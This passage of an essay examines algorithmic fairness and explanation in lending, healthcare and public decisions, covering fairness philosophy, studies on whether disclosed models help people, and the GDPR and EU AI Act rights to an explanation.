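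The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried a target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so its figures may not hold for other algorithms or centres.

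Others have since tried to make such mistakes easier to catch. In 2020 the US Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms that use race and ethnicity. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes the question of whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. But in 2024 there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking models in use, according to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*. The 2025 work on detecting racial bias tested a method for identifying a biased target from small samples, starting with 1,024 patients (3% of the available data).

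### When race appears in an explanation

The health algorithm put Black patients at a disadvantage even though race wasn't one of its inputs. A formula for estimating kidney function did use race. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) describes how the formula's adjustment for race implied that Black people had healthier kidneys than otherwise similar white people, which could restrict Black patients' access to transplants. An explanation that mentioned race would have been a useful warning about the kidney formula, but an explanation of the health algorithm would have been falsely reassuring because it wouldn't have mentioned race.

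A bank may also use a protected trait to correct an unfairness, as in Loi and colleagues' example of equalising error rates. Suppose it gives movers 14 extra points to cancel the penalty for short stays. A mover with an income of 50, one year at her address and a clean record scores 20 + 25 + 2 + 14 = 61 and gets a loan. A stayer with the same details, who has just moved for the first time in years, scores 47 and doesn't. Learning that he would have got the loan as a mover doesn't tell him whether the bank treated him unfairly. He would also have to know how well movers and stayers with short stays repay.

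In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) make three objections to the common idea that a procedure is fair only if it ignores traits like race. Ignoring race often doesn't work, because other inputs, even a neighbourhood's average temperature, can carry the same information. The Black neighbourhoods where American lenders long refused to lend, a practice called redlining, now tend to be hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees. They also think that treating people neutrally would be the wrong goal where past injustice has left them in unequal positions. Their most important objection is that leaving race out of a model makes it hard to see how much race affects the results. An auditor of the bank would have the same trouble if nobody had recorded who was a mover.

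### Which cases are alike

The man who scored 47 would probably complain that the bank treated two similar people differently. Philosophers widely accept that a fair procedure must treat like cases alike. But the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this principle "by itself incomplete", because people also have to decide which similarities matter.

Putting the principle into mathematics doesn't remove that choice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach discuss a version by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, which can be written as

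D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and M(x) gives x's chance of each possible decision. D measures how much the two applicants' chances differ, and d measures how much the applicants themselves differ in ways that matter. Both run from 0 to 1. Two applicants might both have incomes of 50 and clean records, but one has been at her address for one year and the other for eight. Under the original formula they score 47 and 61, so the bank is certain to refuse the first and accept the second, and D is 1. If years at an address don't matter, d is 0 and the bank has broken the rule, but if a seven-year difference matters as much as any difference can, d is 1 and the bank has complied. The inequality is the same in both cases, so the result depends on d, which people have to choose.

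Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that lenders often choose badly. They describe a mortgage company whose model predicts defaults accurately and treats everyone with the same credit risk in the same way. The model rejects four applicants who present the same risk. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she couldn't find affordable childcare. Two are a couple in a formerly redlined district with underfunded schools and a polluting highway nearby. The fourth hasn't suffered comparable injustice.

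In their view, this is procedurally unjust as well as bad for the people refused. Injustice helped make the mother and the couple poor risks, so their cases aren't truly like the fourth applicant's, and the model ignores the difference. They conclude that people must not act on a model's prediction without further thought. A lender should ask whether it could offer different terms or a lower rate, and whether a refusal would harm one applicant more than another. If it can't tell how much injustice has affected someone, it should give them the benefit of the doubt while it finds out more.

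Muralidharan and Savulescu start from the same inequalities and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They take the likelihood of repayment to be a relevant similarity for lenders, because a bank that ignored it would eventually run out of money. But injustice has affected this likelihood in ways that a bank can't fully measure. For example, Black Americans tend to hold less diverse investments with lower yields, even after adjusting for income and education. A bank may be able to see this pattern in an applicant's existing investments, but a first-time investor has none. A model that uses race, or a stand-in such as a name or area code, may therefore predict repayment more accurately. Two people who differ only in race would then differ in a relevant respect, so a procedurally fair lender could treat them differently.

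They don't think this makes the result fair. They agree that banks shouldn't penalise people for their race, but regard doing so as a failure of substantive fairness. That is hard to accept in the case of the first-time investor. Her complaint is that the bank judged her by what other people of her race had done with their savings. This is a complaint about how the bank decided, and she could make it even if she got the loan at a higher rate.

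A different difficulty with Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's view is that someone has to pay for the single mother's cheaper loan. Suppose she and the fourth applicant each have a 10% chance of defaulting on a loan of $10,000, and the bank recovers nothing if they default. The bank needs to charge about 11% interest to break even. If it charges the mother 5%, it gets back $9,450 on average and loses $550. A society might well decide to give her the cheaper loan, but it isn't obvious that the bank owes it to her as a matter of fair procedure, or that other borrowers should bear the cost.

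They also anticipate the objection that so much caution would paralyse lenders. They reply that injustice on a massive scale is worse than slow decisions, and that a lender can act while staying ready to change its mind. For instance, it could approve more loans for disadvantaged groups and treat refusals as easy to revise. They accept that someone could agree with this practical advice without calling it procedural justice. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of fairness a lender has violated, though the two sides still disagree about what the lender must take into account.

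Both sides could object to the original loan formula. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe a fair lender whose model doesn't systematically underestimate how well any race or sex repays. If the same standard applies to movers, the bank fails it. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would also ask why movers move so often. Movers have a stronger claim if landlords keep evicting them unlawfully than if they move because they like a change. An auditor who takes the first view needs records of repayment by group, and one who takes the second also needs to know the groups' history, but the formula contains neither.

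### Measuring fairness from explanations

Some computer scientists have tried to measure procedural fairness by comparing explanations across groups. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, worry about a bank that approves equally qualified men and women for different reasons, such as income for the men and employment history for the women. Comparing approval rates would not reveal this difference.

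Their method has four steps:

1. Pair each person with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar "financial" features, such as income and debts.
2. For both people, calculate how much each input contributed to the model's output, starting from the same baseline. This is a form of feature attribution, with the limits that such methods have.
3. Scale each person's list of contributions to a length of 1, so that only the proportions matter.
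4. Take the distance between the two lists and halve it. The result is 0 if the proportions are the same and 1 if they are exactly opposed.

They trained a neural network to keep this score low, and compared it with an ordinary network and five existing methods for making results fairer. The data included 1,000 German credit records, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census and American mortgage applications from 2024. On the German data, the ordinary network and the five methods scored between 0.54 and 0.56, and the new network scored 0.21. On the census data, the others scored between 0.48 and 0.60, and the new network scored 0.08. The new network also scored lower on the mortgage data, although the paper gives its score as 0.26 in the text and 0.16 in a table.

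These results support the idea that equalising decisions doesn't equalise the contributions behind them. For three of the existing methods, about 90% of people in the German data got the same decision as their counterparts but for what counted as different reasons, compared with 68% for the ordinary network. The new network did best, but this is less impressive because it was the only one trained to do well on this measure.

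A low score can also come from a model that has stopped distinguishing between applicants. In one test on the German data, the researchers trained a network only for accuracy and consistent explanations, and the gap in error rates between men and women disappeared. They suggest that consistent reasoning naturally promotes fair results, but the network may simply have approved everybody, which would also leave no gap. Its F1, a measure of accuracy that combines the share of approvals that were right with the share of good risks approved, was 0.8235. A model that approved everyone would get the same F1, because 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good risks, which makes the two shares 0.7 and 1.

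The measure can show a difference in reasoning where there is none. Suppose the baseline is an income of 40, four years at an address and no missed payments, and the bank matches people on income alone. A stayer with an income of 60 and four years at his address gets 10 points more than the baseline, all from income. His counterpart has an income of 56 and seven years at her address, so she gets 8 more points than the baseline from income and 6 from her address. After scaling, the lists are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the score is 0.32, even though the bank used the same formula for both. Popoola and Sheppard recognise that different inputs can produce a score above zero and rely on close matches to keep this effect small, but they match only on the features they count as financial.

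Choosing those features means deciding again which cases are alike. For the German data, Popoola and Sheppard's list includes how long people have lived at their present residence. If the bank matched people on this too, it would pair each mover with one of the few stayers who had also moved recently. Their explanations would match well, and the 14 points that movers lose on average wouldn't affect the score. The method also requires data on whether each person repaid, which lenders don't have for the people they refused.

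People can also produce explanations that make a biased rule look fair, as Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. They conclude that post-hoc explanations can't certify that a model's procedure is fair. An auditor should therefore check a bank's explanations against its decisions.

### Who gets the readable rule

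A model's predictions can also be readable for some of the people it judges and not for others. Hybrid models apply a short list of rules to the cases the rules fit and send the rest to a black box. One such model, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend, has three rules. One of them predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes won't reoffend. A large collection of decision trees handles everyone the rules don't cover.

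In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly the readable part of such models covers different groups. They calculated the percentage of each group that the rules covered, then subtracted the lowest percentage from the highest. If a bank's rules covered 80% of stayers and 10% of movers, the disparity would be 70 percentage points. Someone who read the rules would see which applicants they covered, but not how many of those applicants were movers.

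The researchers tested four ways of building hybrid models on records of defendants in Florida, the 1994 census data and more recent American employment data. They trained 10,010 models with each method on each dataset and kept the most accurate for comparison. The share of people covered by the rules differed by age, gender or race in nearly every setting. The gaps were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three quarters of people overall. In several cases the gap was close to 100 percentage points, so the rules covered almost everybody in one group and almost nobody in another. For one method, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups.

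Many people got a readable decision from some models and a black-box decision from others that were about equally accurate, so whether they got a readable one depended on which model the developer happened to choose.

The group disparities were fairly easy to reduce. The researchers changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a disparity above 5 points in the training data. Disparities on new data fell substantially, with little loss of accuracy and only slightly longer lists of rules. Error rates also often became more equal between groups. The change did little to reduce the arbitrary treatment of individuals.

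Jabbar Zare and colleagues could train only a sample of the possible accurate models, so the size of these effects is an estimate. It is also unclear how much a person gains from being covered by a rule, since the rule may be crude or the court may never show it to her. The researchers leave it to future studies with real users to test whether covering more people in disadvantaged groups would help those people understand the decisions.

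## Whether people understand what is disclosed

A published rule helps people only if they can use it. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), writes that an algorithm may be opaque to someone because it is secret, because it is complex, or because the person lacks the technical skill to read it.

Disclosure removes secrecy, but it does not ensure that people understand what is disclosed. If the bank published its loan formula as computer code, the refused applicant might be unable to read it. An adviser could help her understand the formula, but not a neural network.

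Most experiments on disclosure use short models described in plain language, which minimises the other two problems. Even under these favourable conditions, the results are mixed.

### Predicting the price of a flat

The founding study is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model, which works much like the loan formula. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Both models predicted the same rounded price for nearly every flat, so almost the only difference between the groups was how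 the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The guess measures how well they can predict the model and the estimate measures how closely they follow it, and a person may do either without the other.

Unsurprisingly, people who saw the weights of the two-input model predicted its outputs best, since they could add $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot in their heads. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. The model was more accurate on typical flats than the participants were, so they would have done better to copy it.

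The model ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced flats with too many bathrooms. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at $700,000 more than a flat of the same size with one bathroom. The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't.

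Three more experiments tested possible reasons for this.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of visible weights on correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Harmful |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual flats | Harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

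Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the weights overloaded people, so they didn't notice how odd the flat was. This fits the last two experiments, in which people did better after studying the flats on their own or reading a warning. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights had the most to read, and they also did worst at predicting the model, following it and estimating prices.

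Weights can still help people find mistakes. The researchers used them to design the unusual flats, since they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. But they knew what to look for and had time to look, whereas the participants were pricing one flat after another for a fee of $1 to $2.50.

The study covered one kind of model and one task, and its participants weren't experts. The two-input model may also have looked crude to them, since they could see six other facts about each flat that it ignored. The participants were like a loan officer who gets advice from a model, whereas the applicant in the loan example has to judge a decision that somebody else has made about her.

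### Judging a refusal of credit

Researchers at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the University of Warwick tested something closer to her task (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025, *Credit where credit is due*). They showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications. Participants imagined that each application was their own, chose whether to accept or challenge the decision, and earned money for correct answers.

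Two of the decisions were correct and three were wrongful refusals. One refusal relied on false data, a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. The other two came from flaws in the algorithm's rule. The algorithm refused someone with an income of £180,000 by looking only at debt collection accounts, and it refused someone else without considering their income of £280,000.

Each participant got one of four explanations. The first and simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and the average for past applicants. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule to that combination. The table leaves out the second, which gave results similar to the third.

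| Share of participants who | All available data | Combined explanation | Combined explanation and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Identified the most important input | 67% | 83% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 76% | 76% |

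People who saw the exact rule knew more about what drove the decisions, so the algorithm was more interpretable to them by the causal definition. They also felt more confident, but they were much less likely to object when the rule was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

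The people who accepted these refusals may have been reasonable, since a cautious lender might refuse someone with a debt collection account whatever she earned. The researchers called a refusal wrong when it didn't match their own prediction of who would miss payments, so the results for flawed rules depend partly on whether participants shared the researchers' view of credit risk. Still, everyone judged the same five cases, so the exact rule made people more willing to accept a refusal.

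The false record is a clearer case, and more than 90% of every group noticed it. This suggests that the applicant with another customer's missed payment on her file would probably notice the error if the bank showed her the entry. The study can't show how much any explanation helped compared with a bare refusal, because every group got an explanation.

### Explanations of language models

Complexity is hardly a problem with a two-input price model or a short credit rule. It is far more serious with a language model, although a language model can produce explanations in ordinary prose. Whether those explanations help people is a separate question from whether they are faithful to what caused the output.

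*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests this directly by asking people and language models to predict how a model will answer follow-up questions, first without its explanation and then with it. The change in their accuracy shows whether the explanation helped or misled them. The human participants judged only some of the explanations, all from GPT-4, which is now an old model. Their main role was to check whether the language models' judgements matched those of people.

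Other work leaves people out. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model to imitate the first, and scores explanations by how much they help it:

score = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

If the imitator predicts 70% of the outputs without the explanations and 78% with them, the explanations score 8 percentage points. The method costs little to run, and the paper cites earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's ratings of explanations. But the imitator has the same architecture as the model it imitates, so it may use details that a person would miss. It also won't lose concentration when there is too much to read, as people seem to have done with the New York flats.

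Researchers also seldom know the correct explanation of a language model's answer, so they can't easily test how much it matters whether an explanation is true. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by simulating an AI, which lets the researchers decide in advance what it responds to. Participants look at a line graph with some parts highlighted and predict how the AI will classify it. Depending on the group, the highlighting overlaps with the parts the AI really uses by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers can then measure how far an explanation can depart from the truth before it stops being useful. The same method wouldn't work on a language model that is already screening CVs, because nobody can decide in advance what it will respond to.

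### Whether people feel fairly treated

Disclosure might also make decisions feel fairer, whether or not people understand them better. Lee and colleagues studied this with 71 people in 23 groups, who used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks that they then took home. Participants rated the fairness of the division when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after they had a chance to change it.

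The explanation first set out the algorithm's rules step by step. In interviews, participants said that this alone didn't make them trust the algorithm or consider its results fair. The explanation then showed how much each person had wanted each item and who had got it. This had more influence. Some people had pitied a companion for the items he got, and thought the division fairer once they learned that he had wanted them. Others thought it less fair after discovering that they had done much better than someone else.

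A few participants came to disagree with the algorithm's definition of fairness, which was to maximise the *product* of everyone's satisfaction. Suppose three people could either get items worth 40 points to each of them, or items worth 70, 60 and 30. The products are 64,000 and 126,000, so the algorithm would choose the unequal division. One participant cared more about equality, but objected to the rule only after seeing what it did in practice.

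In these cases, perceived fairness fell because people had learned something true. An organisation that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would count such explanations as failures.

The explanation also made some people less willing to complain. Eleven found it hard to depart from the algorithm's scores, and seven found it hard to say they were unhappy when the numbers suggested they should be satisfied. Twelve blamed any bad result on the people who had entered their preferences, not on the algorithm.

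In every group, the division seemed fairer once people could change it, although only 22% of the groups did. Some people tried to improve it, found that they couldn't, and accepted it. But every group went through the stages in the same order, and in the last stage people also discussed what they wanted and offered each other items. The study therefore can't separate the effect of control from that of discussion. Its participants were also sharing snacks as equals, whereas a bank's customers can't rearrange its loans.

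A larger study looked at decisions by public authorities. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, asked 4,250 people in Germany to rate three fictional refusals on a scale from 1 to 7. An asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wanted a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate wanted to study for a master's degree in psychology. Some participants read that a human had made the decisions and others that a computer had. They also saw one of five kinds of reason, shown here for the daycare case:

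- *None.* The letter only refused the place.
- *Empty.* The authority had followed the applicable regulations.
- *Abstract.* The authority allocates places according to capacity, so that children get care close to home on the date requested.
- *Causal.* The letter gave the abstract rule and added that the centres the mother had chosen were full.
- *Counterfactual.* The letter gave the abstract rule and added that she might have got a place if she had considered centres further away.

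When no reason was given, people rated human decisions about 0.6 points higher than automated ones. The gap shrank to 0.17 points with causal reasons and 0.21 with counterfactual ones. It remained statistically significant in the daycare case but not in the asylum seeker and graduate cases, though a study of this size could have missed a small difference. A 2025 revision, *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, keeps the main finding. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the paper under that title in 2026.

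The empty reason is more troubling. The graduate learns from it only that the university claims to have followed its own rules, yet it raised the perceived fairness of human decisions by 0.39 points, nearly half as much as a causal reason did (0.82). For automated decisions it raised perceived fairness by 0.30 points, about a quarter of the causal reason's 1.22. When a human turned down the graduate, people rated the empty reason about as highly as the individualised ones.

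Henning and Langenbach asked participants separately whether the decision was fair and whether the applicant was treated appropriately. The two answers were so closely correlated (0.88) that the researchers averaged them. Philosophers distinguish procedural from substantive fairness, but most of these participants seem to have formed a single impression. When people in a survey call a procedure fair, they may therefore be partly expressing how they feel about the result.

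Human involvement can have a similar effect to giving reasons. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Decisions by a human who consulted an algorithm seemed as fair as purely human ones, even if the human barely checked the algorithm's recommendation. The effect was complete among white and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. They warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. The bank whose loan officer accepts whatever the software recommends, for example, may still satisfy its customers with her signature.

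In one experiment in Schöffer's *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (2023), however, people tended to view automated decisions more favourably than human ones, though not always for good reasons. In another, people thought better of a system the more information they had about it. Schöffer points out that a dishonest designer could exploit this to win trust for a bad system.

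### Whether the feeling is evidence

Perceived fairness matters in itself. People are more likely to obey and cooperate with authorities they consider fair, and giving someone a reason can be a way of showing respect. But an organisation might also want to use perceived fairness as evidence, arguing that its decisions must be fair because the people it refuses accept them.

Acceptance is good evidence of fairness only if people would object to unfair treatment. In Belton and colleagues' study, whether participants objected depended heavily on what was wrong with the decision. Among those who saw the exact rule, 93% accepted the correct refusal. Only 7% accepted the refusal based on false data, but 69% accepted the one that ignored the applicant's income.

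Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people correctly and another 1,000 because of false data, and they all respond as the participants did. Then 1,000 people accept their refusals, and 930 of them were refused correctly, so acceptance is strong evidence that the bank's data were right. Now suppose the 1,000 wrongful refusals came from a rule that ignores income. Then 1,620 people accept, and 690 of them were refused wrongly. Someone who accepts her refusal is 57% likely to have been refused correctly, compared with 50% for everyone the bank refused.

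Customers' acceptance is therefore better evidence about the bank's records than about its rules. It may be no evidence about disparities between groups, which a customer can't see from her own letter. Complaints are more informative, since a person who complains may know something the bank doesn't. But she may also be mistaken or just disappointed, so somebody has to check each complaint.

The German study can't show whether people respond to the truth of a reason, because its applicants were fictional and participants couldn't check what the authority wrote. A false statement that the daycare centres were full would have read the same. A real mother could check only by ringing the centres, and a refused borrower often couldn't check at all. If an untrue reason is as convincing as a true one, an organisation can raise its ratings without making better decisions.

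### What helped, and for whom

The evidence favours showing people a few specific things rather than publishing as much as possible.

| What people saw | What it helped them do | What it didn't help with, or made harder |
|---|---|---|
| Two visible weights (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Predict the model | Following good predictions; noticing unusual cases |
| Eight visible weights (same study) | Nothing the study measured | Predicting the model; estimating prices |
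| The recorded data beside the applicant's own details (Belton and colleagues) | Catch a false entry | Catching a bad rule, which many still missed |
| The exact credit rule (same study) | Identify the most important input | Objecting to a bad rule |
| Everyone's preferences and results (Lee and colleagues) | Judge whether a division was fair | Voicing dissatisfaction, for some |
| Individualised reasons (Henning and Langenbach) | See a decision as fairer | Not tested |

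Different people also need different information. An expert with time to study the weights can work out where a model will fail, as the researchers did with the bathrooms. An applicant can check her own record better than any expert, because she knows whether she missed a payment. Few lay people seem able to judge whether a published rule is good, so the bank's critics have to do that for them.

Explanations can also change what officials do. When Schöffer let people override an AI system, they relied on it differently depending on whether its explanations disclosed that it used sensitive information such as gender. These changes had opposing effects on the fairness of the final decisions, so an official who sees that a model uses gender may correct it in ways that make the results more or less fair.

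In all these experiments, participants had at most a few snacks or a small payment at stake, not a loan, a job or a place at university. It is hard to guess how higher stakes would change the results. A woman who has just been refused a mortgage will read her letter more carefully than someone who is paid to imagine it, and she may recognise a false entry at once. But she may also reject a good reason because she is upset, or give up when she learns that correcting the entry means paying for a certificate.

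A lender could test whether people understand its refusal letters by sending refused applicants different versions at random and then auditing all their files. It could count how many people with false entries challenged them, how many got a new decision, and how many others challenged correct entries. The audit would also help some applicants by finding errors they had missed after reading their letters.

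## What courts and statutes require beyond disclosure

Lenders can choose whether to test their refusal letters, but in the European Union they often must explain a refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over automated decisions. The leading ruling on how much explanation those rights include is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU. The case began with a phone contract for €10 a month.

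### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a contract to a woman known in the case as CK after the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically and found that she couldn't afford the €10 payment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The bureau had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and it replied that the rest was a trade secret.

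In October 2019 a federal court ruled in her favour, but she still got nothing. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the bureau had already told her enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. She went to court again, and this time the judges appointed an expert to work out what the bureau owed her. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
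- the mathematical formula;
- the value the bureau had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, as when a credit score treats all stays under seven months alike.

The expert also wanted her to see the scores the bureau had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the bureau was telling the truth. She had good reason to check, because the information it had sent her showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal showed the opposite.

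The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the dispute itself to the national court, as its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had first won.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exemption, it must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their own data and, for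 decisions covered by Article 22, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court read the second article in the light of the first. It held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights to respond to a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Lawyers had disputed for years whether this right existed. The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding by itself, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that there was no such right.

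The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" briefly and in plain language. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that handing over a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation in detail, is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm, but it can't use complexity as an excuse for not explaining, and the person must be able to understand which of her data it used.

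The objection to the formula is that most people couldn't follow it. The bank's three-input formula is easier to follow, because the bank could write out the refused applicant's sum in one line, next to the threshold. That would probably satisfy the Court. A formula with 5,000 inputs almost certainly wouldn't, even if the bank clearly named every input.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna judges could accept a counterfactual explanation showing how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. This is sensible, but it lets the company choose which change to mention. A bureau could tell her that a longer stay at her address would have changed the result, without mentioning that it had also used her sex.

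Such an explanation might also fail to reveal a false entry. The Court dealt with that separately, since people have a right to see their data and check that it is correct, regardless of what the company explains about its logic. The loan applicant needs this right as well as the right to an explanation, because she can learn only from a copy of her file that it includes another customer's missed payment.

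The bureau must also explain why the result the operator relied on differed from the one it had sent CK. This could matter to customers of SCHUFA, which reportedly runs other scores alongside its published one.

### Trade secrets

According to the Court of Justice of the EU, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

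CK may therefore never see the formula, but someone independent of the bureau can compare it with the explanation she got. This addresses secrecy better than publication alone, which lets the public see the design but not check whether the company described CK's assessment truthfully.

### How close this comes to the causal definition

The ruling comes closest to the causal definition of interpretability. The company has to explain a particular result by describing what it actually applied, and stating what would have changed the result may be enough. The Court doesn't require that CK be able to redo the calculation or predict her neighbour's score.

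Miller's definition doesn't perfectly match the Court's requirement. The Court requires an explanation good enough to let someone contest the decision, while Miller's definition doesn't specify a purpose. "Procedure and principles" could also cover general facts about the system that had no effect on CK's own score.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for Muralidharan and Savulescu's proposal that a second model write a good argument for the decision. A bank could still send that argument, but it wouldn't count as the explanation if it didn't match how the first model reached its result. The same goes for a language model's written reasoning, so an employer that uses a language model to screen CVs would do better to rerun the application with changes and report what happens.

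The right to an explanation doesn't include a justification. The bureau has to tell CK how it used her address, but it doesn't have to justify judging people by where they live. If she objects to that practice, she has to say so when she contests the decision.

### Decisions that aren't fully automated

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The Court made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A credit bureau can therefore owe people an explanation even though it does not itself refuse loans. A decision still falls outside the article if a loan officer forms an independent view.

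The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Under *Article 86* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a person can ask for an explanation of a decision made about her "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a human was involved. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and for screening job applicants.

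She can demand that the organisation that used the AI system, not its developer, clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For the man with a gap in his CV, the employer might have to say that a language model ranked the applications, that a recruiter read only the top 50, and that his gap was the main reason for his low rank. He would learn more from this than from the summary of training data that the Act requires from developers of general-purpose models.

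Other EU or national laws may restrict the right in the article. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right, so CK, for example, would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed several parts of it. The first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the new Regulation doesn't amend it. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that the general date still applies to everything not on the list of exceptions. On paper, then, people have had this right since August 2026.

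A company could dispute that by arguing that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk is also postponed. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly, and that lawmakers did not postpone it when they chose which provisions to delay.

The other argument is harder to answer. The Regulation amended Article 111 so that the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Read literally, this means that if a bank never significantly changes the design of a lending model it uses today, its applicants might not get the right even in 2028. By contrast, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

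Article 111 refers to the whole Act, but there is a case for reading its exemption more narrowly. According to the Regulation's preamble, the exemption is meant to spare existing systems additional requirements and certification, and a bank can explain a refusal without redesigning or certifying anything. Until a court decides, a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 if she can use the GDPR instead.

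The postponement also affects her because it delays the duty to tell people that a high-risk system helped make a decision about them. Someone who doesn't know that a model rejected them has little reason to ask what role it played. The duty to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them is also in the postponed part of Chapter III.

A change in the Regulation now allows organisations that use high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This should help auditors with part of the problem they face when nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, but organisations that use these systems aren't required to check for bias.

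### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. They would have replaced the right not to face solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. They would also have made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

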